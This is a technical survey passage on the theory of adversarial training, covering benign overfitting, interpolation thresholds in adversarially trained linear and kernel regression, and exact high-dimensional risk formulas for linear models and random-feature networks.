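Training longer makes the classifier less robust here, because the first gradient step already gives the plain sum. The theorem's bound after t steps includes an extra error term proportional to ‖μ‖ log n/log t. Ignoring constants, this term becomes small enough in the example only after about 10²⁰ steps. The bound is therefore very pessimistic early in training, when the classifier is most robust.

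### Why the regression results point the other way

All the training margins in this example are equal, so the max-margin classifier, after rescaling, is also the minimum-norm interpolator of the ±1 labels. The two settings therefore differ in the data and in how errors are counted, not in the fitted vector.

The vector has length 0.026 when rescaled to fit the labels exactly, so an attack of radius 1 changes the prediction by at most 0.026. In the regression examples that became fragile, the many weak directions had a small total variance T, and the fitted noise had squared length nσ²/T. Here every noise coordinate has variance 1, so T is about 100,000. Hao and Zhang's theorem requires the label noise variance to be much larger than T/n = 1,000, but labels of ±1 cannot have a variance above 1.

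The classifier's robustness depends on the adversary's radius staying bounded as the inputs get longer. A typical input has length about √d, and the theorem's first assumption keeps ‖μ‖ below √(d/n). Even the best classifier's boundary is therefore less than 1/√n of a typical input's length from the cluster centres. If the adversary could move each input by a fixed fraction of its length, every classifier would fail once n was large enough.

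Whether the rescaled vector predicts well also depends on the loss. At a cluster centre it predicts 0.4, while the average given label is 0.8, so it is a poor fit as a regression. It is still an almost perfect classifier, because only the sign of the prediction counts and 0.4 is 15 times the prediction's standard deviation.

The proof assumes that wrong labels are rare, but this assumption seems to matter less in the example. With 30 of the 100 labels wrong, the same calculation still puts a cluster centre 6.6 from the boundary.

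### Short means and attacks on every coordinate

Reducing ‖μ‖² to 100 leaves the max-margin classifier accurate but fragile, as in regression. Its distance drops to 2.4, so it misclassifies about 0.9 per cent of inputs without an attack. A Euclidean attack of radius 2, which is 0.6 per cent of a typical input's length, raises this to 36 per cent. The best classifier has a distance of 10 and makes practically no errors under the same attack.

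Lengthening μ helps only up to a point. With ‖μ‖² = 10,000, the best classifier's distance is 100, but the max-margin classifier's is about 36. The signal is so strong that fitting a wrong label requires more than six times as much weight as fitting a correct one, which tilts the boundary.

Attacks that move every coordinate are much more damaging. For p > 2, the adversarial bound subtracts ε·d^(1/q−1/2) from B instead of ε, and the factor d^(1/q−1/2) approaches √d as p grows. Chen and colleagues' sufficient condition is a radius of order ‖μ‖/d^(1/q) or less. This is stricter than the condition for low standard risk by a factor of √d, or 316 in the example, though they call it slightly stronger. Their theorem covers every finite p, and they test the ℓ∞ attack only in experiments.

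How much an ℓ∞ attack hurts the interpolator relative to the best classifier depends on how the signal is spread across coordinates. If μ is spread evenly over the 100,000 coordinates, with 0.1 in each, an attack can move a cluster centre across the best classifier's boundary at a radius of 0.1, and across the ordinary max-margin classifier's at about 0.06. If μ lies along a single coordinate, the radius needed rises to 31.6 for the best classifier but only to about 0.07 for the max-margin classifier, because fitting the noise still puts weight on all the other coordinates. Donhauser and colleagues found a similar spread of weight in robust max-margin classifiers trained without label noise.

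Sanyal and colleagues also used two clusters in their experiment with two images of digits, but fitting wrong labels made their network easy to attack. The experiment violates the assumptions above because it had 4,000 training examples in only 784 dimensions, and the attack's perturbation can have a Euclidean length of 7.

### Simulations and filtered images

Chen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 50 examples with 10 per cent label noise and up to about 2,500 dimensions, and averaged the results over ten runs. The attack radius was 0.1 for Euclidean attacks and 0.01 for ℓ∞ attacks. Every classifier fitted all of its training labels. As the dimension grew, both risks fell steadily towards 0.1, the lowest possible value, when ‖μ‖ was d^0.3 or d^0.4. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.2, which grows too slowly for the theorem to apply, they fell at first and then rose. Two-layer ReLU networks showed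 similar trends.

Since n² log n is about 9,800 here, the favourable results extend beyond the dimensions the theorem covers. But the Euclidean attacks were very weak. At d = 2,500 and ‖μ‖ = d^0.2, by the calculation above, an attack raises the max-margin classifier's error against the true labels from 2.4 to 3.0 per cent. The simulations therefore test whether overfitting is benign more than whether it is robust.

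For the 2023 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also adversarially trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the images and kept only those it gave a high probability. After this filtering, late training caused essentially no drop in robust accuracy on aeroplanes and cars alone, and a much smaller drop on all ten classes than with the original data. They take this as partial support for the theory, but the filter probably also removes unusual images, so the remaining data may simply be easier.

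### Two-layer networks

Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, extend the result to networks with one hidden layer. They object that Chen and colleagues never show that their trained classifier has a small robust training error, and therefore call the claim of benign overfitting questionable. The objection seems too strong. Chen and colleagues assume that some linear classifier fits every perturbed training input, and their classifier converges in direction to one that does. They also bound the rate of convergence, but don't derive an explicit bound showing that the robust training error becomes small.

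Wang and colleagues use the same two clusters, with noise that is also strongly log-concave, as standard Gaussian noise is. The output weights are fixed, half at +1 and half at −1, and training adjusts only the hidden weights. These start very small and in matching pairs, so the network's initial output is zero. The attack's size is measured in Euclidean norm. As before, d must be at least a large constant times n‖μ‖² and roughly n², and η must be small. For ReLU, ‖μ‖² must also be at least of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors.

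After enough steps the network fits every perturbed training input, and with high probability

standard risk ≤ η + 2exp(−c·n‖μ‖⁴/d), and

adversarial risk ≤ η + 2exp(−c(‖μ‖²√(n/d)/C − ε)²),

the latter for ε up to ‖μ‖²√(n/d)/C. Apart from constants, ‖μ‖²√(n/d) is the distance from a cluster centre to the boundary of the plain sum. Wang and colleagues' bound thus includes the factor of √n that is missing from Chen and colleagues'.

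The proof works because the network behaves almost like a linear classifier. The first gradient step is much larger than the small initial weights, and it makes the network classify every training input correctly. After that, the training examples' influences on the gradient stay within a constant factor of one another. But the weights move far from where they started, so this is not the neural tangent kernel regime of Hao and Zhang's network theorem.

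Wang and colleagues allow training perturbations as long as ‖μ‖. Their bound on adversarial risk covers only perturbations on the scale of ‖μ‖²√(n/d), which is much smaller than ‖μ‖ because they assume d is large compared with n‖μ‖². They also prove that no classifier can achieve adversarial risk below one half once the perturbation size ε reaches ‖μ‖, because the adversary can then move both cluster centres to the same point.

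The paper's simulations used 100 training examples, 10 per cent label noise, 1,000 hidden units and an attack radius of a tenth of ‖μ‖, with ‖μ‖ ranging from 1 to 10 and d from 1,000 to 18,000. Standard accuracy changed from high to low where d was proportional to ‖μ‖⁴, and robust accuracy did so where d was proportional to ‖μ‖². The formula for the plain sum's distance predicts both patterns. With 1,000 dimensions, the robust training loss went to zero while the robust test error approached the noise level of 0.1. Every d tested was below n² log n, about 46,000, so the theorem's conditions again look stricter than necessary. An experiment on the MNIST digits 0 and 1 gave similar patterns, but it had no wrong labels, so it did not test whether the model could fit noise and stay robust.

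### Vision transformers

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and uses attention weights to set how much each patch contributes to the output. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version with a single attention layer followed by fixed output weights. In each input, one patch contains the signal, either μ₊ or μ₋ depending on the class. These vectors are perpendicular and have the same length ‖μ‖. The other patches contain only Gaussian noise, with variance v in almost every direction. The adversary can move every patch by up to ε.

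All the labels are correct, so "overfitting" here means only that the robust training loss is close to zero. A model that uses just the signal patch can do this without memorising anything, so the result is weaker evidence about noisy labels than the two theorems above.

The main condition is that n‖μ‖²/(dv) is at least a constant. For v = 1, this puts a lower limit on n‖μ‖²/d, which Chen and colleagues need to be small so that their classifier can fit the wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues also require d to be much larger than n². Together, the two conditions make ‖μ‖² larger than v√d. This is at least as demanding as Chen and colleagues' assumption of a large ‖μ‖, which Zhang and colleagues say their analysis doesn't need.

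Their theorem distinguishes two ranges of attack radius. If ε is at most of order ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width, attention learns to favour the signal patch, much as in ordinary training. For larger radii, up to order ‖μ‖, the attention weights stay nearly uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It then needs a stronger signal, and its training time grows by a factor equal to the number of patches. In both ranges the adversarial risk is at most

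exp(−c(‖μ‖²/v)(1 − ε/‖μ‖)²).

No classifier can be robust to an adversary with a radius of 0.71‖μ‖. The vectors μ₊ and μ₋ are √2‖μ‖ apart, so this adversary can move both to the point halfway between them. The two classes then look identical, and every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least one half. The formula appears to allow robustness at any radius below ‖μ‖, and Zhang and colleagues describe their range of radii as almost tight because no classifier can be robust beyond ‖μ‖. Given the lower limit, the bound can hold only if the unspecified constant in "order ‖μ‖" is below 0.71.

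The simulations used 16 patches of 1,024 dimensions each, 2 to 22 training examples, and an attack radius of 5 per cent of ‖μ‖. Test accuracy, with and without the attack, rose from low to high where n‖μ‖²/(dv) passed a roughly constant value. A transformer with two attention layers showed the same boundary on MNIST images with added Gaussian noise. The paper also reports consistent results for CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and a standard-size vision transformer.

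## When does adversarial training return the minimum-norm interpolator?

Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, found that adversarial training returns exactly the minimum-norm interpolator when features outnumber samples and the attack radius is small enough. The trained model fits every original label, even though no linear model with nonzero coefficients can fit every perturbed training input exactly. This is the same model that becomes fragile when it fits noise.

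Adversarial training with radius ε minimises

(1/n) Σ (|yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ| + ε‖θ‖)²,

where ‖θ‖ is again the dual norm, which is the sum of the absolute coefficients if the attack can change every feature by up to ε. Each term is the square of a nonnegative convex function, so the whole loss is convex and a standard solver can find its global minimum. Deep networks have no such formula, so training them this way requires a numerical search for each perturbation.

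### One training example

With a single example (x, y) and a Euclidean attack, the best θ lies along x, because a perpendicular part would lengthen θ without changing the prediction. Write θ = c·yx/‖x‖², so that the model predicts cy. For c between 0 and 1 the loss is

y²(1 − c + cε/‖x‖)².

The expression in brackets is linear in c. If ε is less than ‖x‖, it falls as c rises, so c = 1, an exact fit, is best. If ε is greater, c = 0 is best. At ε = ‖x‖, all c from 0 to 1 are equally good. An adversary with that radius can move the input to the origin, where every linear model predicts zero.

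### The threshold for many examples

Suppose the training inputs are linearly independent, so an exact fit exists. Let θ̂ be the minimum-norm interpolator, and let αᵢ be the rate at which ‖θ̂‖ changes when label yᵢ changes. For Euclidean attacks, α = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y/‖θ̂‖.

Now let the fit miss label i by a small amount h, in the direction that shortens the coefficients. This adds h to the error under attack on example i. It also reduces the norm by |αᵢ|h, which subtracts ε|αᵢ|h from the error under attack on all n examples. Missing the label therefore pays only if nε|αᵢ| exceeds 1, and the exact fit is optimal up to the radius

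ε̄ = 1/(n · max|αᵢ|).

In 2023 Ribeiro and colleagues proved that this threshold is exact. They obtain α from the dual problem, which is to maximise αᵀy while keeping Xᵀα at most 1 in the attack's norm. The maximum equals ‖θ̂‖, and for any change v in the coefficients the solution satisfies

‖θ̂ + v‖ − ‖θ̂‖ ≥ αᵀXv ≥ −max|αᵢ| · Σ|xᵢᵀv|.

Substituting this into the training loss shows that the change v raises the loss by at least

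2ε‖θ̂‖ · (1/n − ε·max|αᵢ|) · Σ|xᵢᵀv|,

which is never negative when ε ≤ ε̄. Above the threshold, missing the label with the largest |αᵢ| lowers the loss. If the dual problem has several solutions, the one whose largest entry is smallest sets the threshold.

Ridge regression has no such threshold. Its squared error barely changes when the fit first misses a label, so any positive penalty leads to some shrinkage. The adversarial loss contains the product of ‖θ‖ and the absolute residual, which grows in proportion to the residual even when the residual is tiny.

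Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a simpler guarantee in their first paper, that training interpolates whenever ε is below the smallest nonzero entry of X in absolute value. The guarantee fails when nearly parallel inputs have different labels. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.0001) with labels 1 and −1, the condition allows any radius below 1. But the only exact fit has coefficients 20,001 and −20,000, and even at a radius of 0.0001 the zero model has a lower adversarial loss than this fit.

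### Why the threshold grows with dimension

Additional independent features make the inputs longer and closer to perpendicular, so fitting a label takes smaller coefficients. If the inputs are exactly perpendicular and all have length ‖x‖, the threshold for Euclidean attacks is

ε̄ = (‖x‖/√n) · (root-mean-square label)/(largest absolute label).

When each feature has variance 1, ‖x‖ is about √d, so the threshold grows like √d. In experiments with simulated and real data, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the threshold also grew relative to the typical input length. For independent features of equal variance, the formula implies that this relative growth stops once the inputs are nearly perpendicular. With 60 samples and Gaussian labels, the threshold levels off at about 5 per cent of the input length. This limit is lower with more samples.

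### Crossing the threshold

As ε rises past ε̄, the coefficients shrink, reaching zero at ε = ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where the numerator uses the attack's norm. For perpendicular inputs of equal length, the ratio of this radius to ε̄ is the largest absolute label divided by the average absolute label. With 60 Gaussian labels the ratio is about 3, so tripling ε from ε̄ takes the model from an exact fit to predicting zero everywhere. If the labels also have equal absolute values, the ratio is 1 and the solution jumps from the exact fit to zero, as it does with a single example. In general, the solution under a Euclidean attack changes steeply but continuously.

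Ribeiro and colleagues checked the threshold on 60 samples with 200 independent Gaussian features. When they reduced the radius in adversarial training, training error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold. It declined only gradually when they weakened the penalty in ridge regression and the lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute coefficients. They saw the same pattern with other simulated features and with genetic data from wheat.

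### Lasso, ridge and a radius that ignores the noise level

Suppose every label is positive and larger than the size of its prediction, and each feature averages zero over the training set. All residuals are then positive and their average is the mean label ȳ, so expanding the square gives

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)² + 2εȳ‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖².

When attacks change every feature, adversarial training gives a lasso solution for some penalty, so many of the coefficients can be exactly zero. When attacks are Euclidean, it gives a ridge solution for some penalty, but the term proportional to ‖θ‖ makes all the coefficients zero at a finite radius, whereas ridge regression only shrinks them towards zero as its penalty grows. Ribeiro and colleagues tested both kinds of training on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. As regularisation increased, the coefficients closely followed those of lasso and ridge,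 except that under Euclidean training they all reached zero at a radius of about 0.3.

The square-root lasso is also closely related to adversarial training. It minimises the root-mean-square residual plus a multiple of the sum of absolute coefficients. The two methods can both be derived by fitting to the worst perturbation of the whole data matrix, except that adversarial training limits the change to each example and the square-root lasso limits the change to each feature.

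Both methods also allow a good setting without knowledge of the noise level. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if the adversary can change every feature by up to ε, and ε exceeds 3‖Xᵀξ‖_∞/‖ξ‖₁, the average squared error against the true function at the training inputs is at most

8ε‖θ*‖₁(mean|ξᵢ| + 10ε‖θ*‖₁).

The required radius does not depend on the noise level σ, because doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the formula for the radius. With Gaussian noise and bounded features, a radius of order √(log d/n) is enough, whereas the corresponding lasso penalty must also be proportional to σ.

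For large n, this radius, which guarantees accurate prediction, is too large for the trained model to interpolate. An interpolator's error at the training inputs is the noise, with mean square about σ², whereas the bound on prediction error tends to zero when log d is small compared with n.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained on 252 of 504 wheat lines and predicted a trait from 1,000 to 16,000 genetic markers. With 1,000 markers, the tuned lasso and adversarial training against changes to every feature clearly beat the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. With more markers, the three methods performed similarly. In a further test, they set the radius by substituting a random Gaussian vector for the unknown noise, and adversarial training did about as well as a cross-validated lasso. They had to replace the factor of 3 with 0.5 because the theoretical value was too conservative,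 so choosing the radius still involved some tuning.

### A low training loss does not mean robustness

The minimum-norm interpolator minimises the adversarial loss for every radius up to ε̄, so a larger threshold might seem to imply a more robust model. Ribeiro and colleagues offer a bound to formalise this intuition. For a test attack of radius ε, the square root of the adversarial risk exceeds the square root of the standard risk by at most

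(ε/ε̄) · √(adversarial training loss at radius ε̄).

But the interpolator has no residuals, so its training loss at that radius is ε̄²‖θ̂‖². The threshold cancels, leaving a bound of ε‖θ̂‖. Ribeiro and Schön had already shown that every linear model satisfies this bound with its own norm in place of ‖θ̂‖. If the test attack changes every feature but training used Euclidean attacks, the bound grows by a factor of √d.

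The training loss can be misleading, as the earlier example with 100 samples, one strong direction and 10,000 weak ones shows. The threshold in that example is typically about 0.037, so adversarial training at a radius of 0.03 returns the minimum-norm interpolator. The table compares three models under Euclidean attacks of that radius, using the same approximations as before.

| Model | Training loss under attack | Loss under attack on new inputs, noisy labels | Adversarial risk against the true function |
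|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.09 | 1.60 | 0.18 |
| Ridge, nλ = 10 | 0.89 | 1.08 | 0.03 |
| True function | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.001 |

The ranking on the training set is the reverse of the ranking on new inputs. Fitting the noise removes training residuals of about 1 but requires a coefficient vector of length 10, which lets the adversary add only 0.3 to each error at this radius. On a new example the noise is different, so having fit the training noise doesn't reduce the error, and the adversary can still add 0.3.

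Adversarial training can stop returning the interpolator as the interpolator becomes more fragile. Ribeiro and colleagues also show that the threshold ε̄ multiplied by ‖θ̂‖ is at most the average absolute label. In Hao and Zhang's theorem ‖θ̂‖ grows without bound, so if the average absolute label stays bounded, the threshold tends to zero and adversarial training at any fixed radius eventually selects a different model. In the example, the threshold is only about 0.0025 with 10,000 samples and 100 million weak directions.

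### Faster solvers

General-purpose convex solvers are slow on problems with many features, so Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) develop specialized methods in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*. For regression, they use the fact that, for positive a and b, (a + b)² is the minimum of a²/w + b²/(1 − w) over w between 0 and 1. If a is the absolute residual and b is ε‖θ‖, Euclidean adversarial training becomes a weighted ridge regression once the weights w are fixed. The algorithm alternates between solving that regression and updating the weights, and a similar one handles attacks on every feature. For classification, they treat the norm as an extra variable and use projected gradient descent.

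On the wheat data, their solver converged in under five minutes, while the general-purpose package CVXPY had not converged after a day. Adversarial training with a default radius explained 35 per cent of the variance in the trait, compared with 38 per cent for a cross-validated lasso, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely.

### Perturbing the features of a kernel

For a kernel model, finding the worst perturbation of an input is usually intractable, because the prediction is a nonlinear function of the input. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, instead let the adversary perturb the kernel's features, in which the model is linear. If r is the radius in feature space and ‖f‖ the norm of the function in the kernel's space, the worst squared error is

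(|y − f(x)| + r‖f‖)².

The same derivation gives a threshold for kernels. With weights a = K⁻¹y, adversarial training returns the minimum-norm kernel interpolator f for every r up to ‖f‖/(n · max|aᵢ|).

The feature-space loss is an upper bound on the loss under any input attack that moves the features by at most r. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), moving an input by Δ moves its features by √(2 − 2exp(−γ‖Δ‖²)). The guarantee therefore covers input attacks of radius up to

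√((1/γ) ln(2/(2 − r²))).

Ribeiro and colleagues print the formula with r in place of r², which overstates the guaranteed radius when r is below 1. With γ = 1 and r = 0.1, the printed formula gives about 0.23, but the guaranteed radius is about 0.07.

As in the linear case, choosing the radius r does not require knowing the noise level σ. With r proportional to 1/√n, the bound on the error at the training inputs is of order σB/√n, where B is the norm of the true function. For kernel ridge regression with a penalty chosen without knowing σ/B, the corresponding bound is of order (σ² + B²)/√n.

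They tested the method on the Abalone regression dataset. The table gives R², the share of label variance that the model explains. R² is negative when the model does worse than always predicting the mean label.

| Training method | No attack | Euclidean attack, 0.1 | Every feature changed by up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space, default radius | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
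| Feature-space, r = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input-space, every feature | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The default radius improved robustness without measurably reducing accuracy, while the larger radius gave more protection against the strongest attack but reduced the explained variance by a third. Training directly on input attacks barely helped, even against the kind of attack used in training. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. They also report the training radius for the input-space baseline inconsistently, as 0.05 in the text and 0.1 in the table, so the result is weak evidence against input-space training in general.

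In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) use approximate adversarial training against input perturbations. They also find that kernel classifiers trained without it can be much more robust than ordinarily trained neural networks, by up to 40 percentage points in multiclass image tasks. They suggest that interpolating or nearly interpolating the training data may be compatible with robustness. However, the standard image datasets they use contain few wrong labels, so these models had little noise to fit.

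## What do exact formulas say about adversarial training as models grow?

In regression, adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator only up to a threshold perturbation radius. Above that radius, the trained model no longer fits every training label, so results about interpolators don't apply to it. To calculate its risk, theorists let the number of samples n and the number of features d grow together while the ratio d/n stays fixed. In this proportional limit, the risk no longer depends on the particular training set.

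### From a random problem to a few equations

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) studies independent standard Gaussian features and labels y = xᵀθ* + ξ. Ordinary least squares with more samples than features shows the method in a simple case. Let z = θ − θ* be the coefficient error. Least squares minimises ‖Xz − ξ‖, which is the largest value of uᵀ(Xz − ξ) over vectors u of length at most one.

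The random matrix X appears only in the term uᵀXz. A result called the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, which sharpens an older inequality by Gordon, lets one replace this term by

‖z‖gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀz,

where g and h are vectors of n and d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The minimum has the same limit as before, because the problem is convex in z and concave in u.

The new problem is much easier because only lengths matter. The best u points along ‖z‖g − ξ, whose length is about √n·√(‖z‖² + σ²). For a given length r = ‖z‖, the best z points directly against h, whose length is about √d. It remains to minimise

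√n·√(r² + σ²) − √d·r

over the single number r. Setting the derivative to zero gives r² = σ²γ/(1 − γ) with γ = d/n, which is the formula of Hastie and colleagues for this case.

Adversarial training takes one more step at the start, which is to replace each squared error by its worst case, (|y − xᵀθ| + ε‖θ‖)². Let θ* have length 1, and write θ as (1 − s)θ* plus a perpendicular part of length b, so that ‖θ‖² = (1 − s)² + b². The comparison theorem then reduces training to choosing s, b and the training errors v so as to minimise the average of (|v| + ε‖θ‖)², subject to

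average of (w − v)² ≤ (d/n)·b².

Here w is Gaussian with variance σ² + s² + b², the same distribution as the model's error on a fresh example. The constraint limits how much the perpendicular coefficients can make training errors differ from test errors. Javanmard and colleagues write an equivalent problem in five scalar variables, which a computer solves quickly. Its predictions closely match their simulations with 1,000 features.

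The solution sets v to zero wherever |w| is below a cut-off and shrinks it towards zero elsewhere. An adversarially trained linear model therefore fits some labels exactly and misses the others.

### The trade-off in linear regression

Javanmard and colleagues measure errors against noisy labels, so even the true function has a standard risk of σ². They find that, with unlimited data, every model on the best possible trade-off curve between standard and adversarial risk is a shrunken copy of the true coefficients θ*. For σ² = 1 and a test attack of radius 0.5, the curve starts at the true function, with standard risk 1.00 and adversarial risk 2.05. It ends at a model whose coefficients are about 52 per cent as large as the true ones, with standard risk 1.23 and adversarial risk 1.76.

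This trade-off, though it has been called fundamental, depends on letting the adversary change the correct answer. If the adversary may use only consistent perturbations, which leave the correct answer unchanged, the true function minimizes both standard and adversarial risk.

With finite data, varying the training radius gives a curve worse than the best possible one. Javanmard and colleagues prove that it approaches the best possible curve as n/d grows, so adversarial training with a suitable radius is optimal when data are plentiful. The table, computed by solving the equations above, uses a fixed radius of 0.5 for both training and testing, with σ² = 1. Ordinary training means least squares when d is below n and the minimum-norm interpolator when d is above n.

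| d/n | Ordinary training: standard risk | Ordinary training: adversarial risk | Adversarial training: standard risk | Adversarial training: adversarial risk | Labels fitted exactly by adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 1.23 | 1.76 | almost none |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.28 | 1.25 | 1.84 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 4.10 | 1.42 | 2.31 | 8% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1.88 | 3.31 | 27% |
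| 2 | 2.50 | 4.42 | 2.40 | 4.20 | 87% |
| 5 | 2.05 | 2.93 | 2.05 | 2.93 | over 99.9% |

Adversarial training raises the standard risk with ten samples per feature but lowers it considerably with two. The reduction occurs because adversarial training adds regularisation, which ordinary least squares has too little of. Javanmard and colleagues likewise report that a small or moderate training radius lowers standard risk when features outnumber samples, and that adversarial training starts to do harm at a smaller radius when data is plentiful.

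Double descent still occurs under adversarial training, but the peak is lower and occurs at a larger model. In the table's setting, both risks peak at roughly 1.7 features per sample instead of one. Beyond the peak, the model fits nearly every label, and by d/n = 5 it is almost the minimum-norm interpolator. The lowest risk in the table still comes before the peak, where samples far outnumber features, as Javanmard and colleagues also find.

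A model that always predicts zero has a risk of 2.00 with or without an attack. Under attack, the adversarially trained model does worse than this in the d/n = 0.5 row and every row below it. The training radius is part of the problem. At d/n = 2, training with radius 1 instead of 0.5 lowers the standard risk from 2.40 to 1.90 and the adversarial risk at test radius 0.5 from 4.20 to 2.91. Matching the training radius to the expected attack is therefore a poor choice when features outnumber samples.

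### Classifying two Gaussian clusters

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, apply the same method to two Gaussian clusters centred at μ and −μ. In the simplest case each feature has variance 1 within a cluster, and ‖μ‖ stays fixed as n and d grow. Under Euclidean attacks, a linear classifier θ then has

standard accuracy Φ(μᵀθ/‖θ‖) and robust accuracy Φ(μᵀθ/‖θ‖ − ε),

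where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. Both accuracies rise with μᵀθ/‖θ‖, so whatever improves one improves the other. The trade-off in regression came from shrinking the coefficients, and shrinking doesn't change a classifier's predictions.

A linear classifier can put every perturbed training input on the correct side of its boundary only if n/d, the number of training samples per dimension, is below a threshold. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi derive a formula for this threshold. For ‖μ‖ = 1, it is about 3.7 without an attack, 1.5 at ε = 0.5 and 0.7 at ε = 1.

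Below the threshold, Euclidean adversarial training doesn't affect standard accuracy, because the robust max-margin classifier has the same direction at every radius. With ‖μ‖ = 1, standard accuracy falls from 72 per cent at n/d = 2 to 68 per cent at n/d = 0.5, according to the formulas, compared with 84 per cent for the best possible classifier. At ε = 0.25, the corresponding robust accuracies are 63, 59 and 77 per cent.

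Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find no double descent here. Standard accuracy falls steadily as d/n grows, because extra dimensions add noise while ‖μ‖ stays the same. Chen and colleagues let ‖μ‖ grow with d, which allowed them to prove that their max-margin classifiers stay accurate and robust in very high dimension. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi note that double descent occurs in related models without an adversary, when the classifier is given only some of the relevant features.

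Above the threshold, no classifier fits every perturbed input, and Euclidean adversarial training improves standard accuracy. If the adversary can instead change every feature by up to ε, adversarial training below the threshold reduces standard accuracy, while above the threshold increasing ε first raises standard accuracy and then lowers it. The turning point depends on n/d. These predictions agree well with simulations in 400 dimensions.

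*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) derives the limiting error under the same type of attack when a noisy linear rule generates the labels. Its formulas also cover correlated features.

### Wider networks with random features

In all these models, adding a parameter also adds an input dimension, so the formulas can't separate the effect of a larger model from that of higher-dimensional data. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, separate them by analysing a random-features model with m hidden units,

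f(x) = Σ βⱼ(max(0, wⱼᵀx) − 1/√(2π)).

The random weights wⱼ have length 1 and stay fixed, so training adjusts only the βⱼ. The constant 1/√(2π) makes each unit's average output zero. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and each label is a linear function of the input, with coefficient vector θ* of length 1, plus noise of variance σ². In both training and testing, the attack can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. Training uses no ridge penalty, and n, m and d all grow in proportion.

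Hassani and Javanmard's proof has three main steps:

1. A perturbation of fixed length rarely switches a hidden unit on or off, since a typical input has length √d. The network is therefore almost linear near each input, and the attack adds ε times the length of the gradient to the error. This length, G, is nearly the same at almost every input.
2. For calculating risk, each hidden unit behaves like ½wⱼᵀx plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.30. The second term stands in for the nonlinear part of the unit's output.
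3. The problem now has Gaussian features, so the comparison theorem reduces it to a problem in five scalar variables, as in linear regression.

Write q = ½Σβⱼwⱼ for the network's linear part. The adversarial risk is then

M² + ε²G² + 2√(2/π)·εMG,

where M² = σ² + ‖q − θ*‖² + 0.09‖β‖² is the standard risk. For nearly perpendicular random weights, their expression for the gradient simplifies to G² ≈ ‖q‖² + ¼‖β‖².

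When the radius is close to zero, the adversarial risk shows the usual double descent as m/n, the number of hidden units per training example, increases. The risk peaks at m = n and is lowest for infinitely wide networks. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 match the theory at this radius and at larger ones.

A stronger adversary changes the shape of the curve. With three samples per dimension, Hassani and Javanmard report the following:

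- Without label noise and with ε up to 0.5, the risk is lowest at a finite width above m = n, and rises as the network gets wider. With σ² = 0.5 the same happens for ε up to 0.05.
- With ε of 1 or more, the risk first rises with width, peaks somewhere above m = n and then falls. But it always stays above 1 + σ², the risk of a model that always predicts zero.
- The peak moves to wider networks as ε grows.

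Extra width looks worse when there is more data. At ε = 0.1 and one noise level, the risk rises over the whole plotted range of m/n when there are 100 or 1,000 samples per dimension. At another noise level, the best network has fewer hidden units than training examples even with only ten samples per dimension. This is understandable, because with 100 samples per dimension, a network with a tenth as many units as samples has ten units per dimension, which is plenty to represent a linear function.

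### Why very wide networks forget the signal

The formulas for M and G also show that, under ordinary training, the minimum-norm fit of an infinitely wide network (m/n → ∞) is the same as linear ridge regression with nλ ≈ 0.36d, because the nonlinear parts of the hidden units act as a ridge penalty. With three samples per dimension and σ² = 0.5, its standard risk is about 0.69, within 0.01 of the risk under the best ridge penalty.

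Adversarial training penalises G, the steepness of the network, and a wide network can memorise labels with very little steepness. It can choose output weights whose linear part q is zero and use only the nonlinear parts to fit every training label. This requires

G² ≈ 2.75·(1 + σ²)·n/(m − n − d),

which tends to zero as m grows. The network then has almost no training loss even under attack. Any solution with such a low loss must have a small G, and therefore a small q and a small ‖β‖. On new inputs it predicts almost zero, so its adversarial risk tends to 1 + σ², the same as that of a network with no hidden units.

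A network whose linear part equals θ* has G of at least 1. In the example with three samples per dimension and σ² = 0.5, memorising everything gives a G below 1 once m exceeds about 5.5n. The comparison doesn't involve ε, so any positive radius, however small, leads to the same limit. This fits Hassani and Javanmard's finding that the risk rises again at large widths even for weak attacks. The favourable limit at infinite width therefore holds only when the training radius is exactly zero.

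The resulting network's output hardly changes under attack, but its risk is high because it has learned nothing about the true function. In the linear benign-overfitting examples, by contrast, the model was accurate on average, but an attack ruined its predictions.

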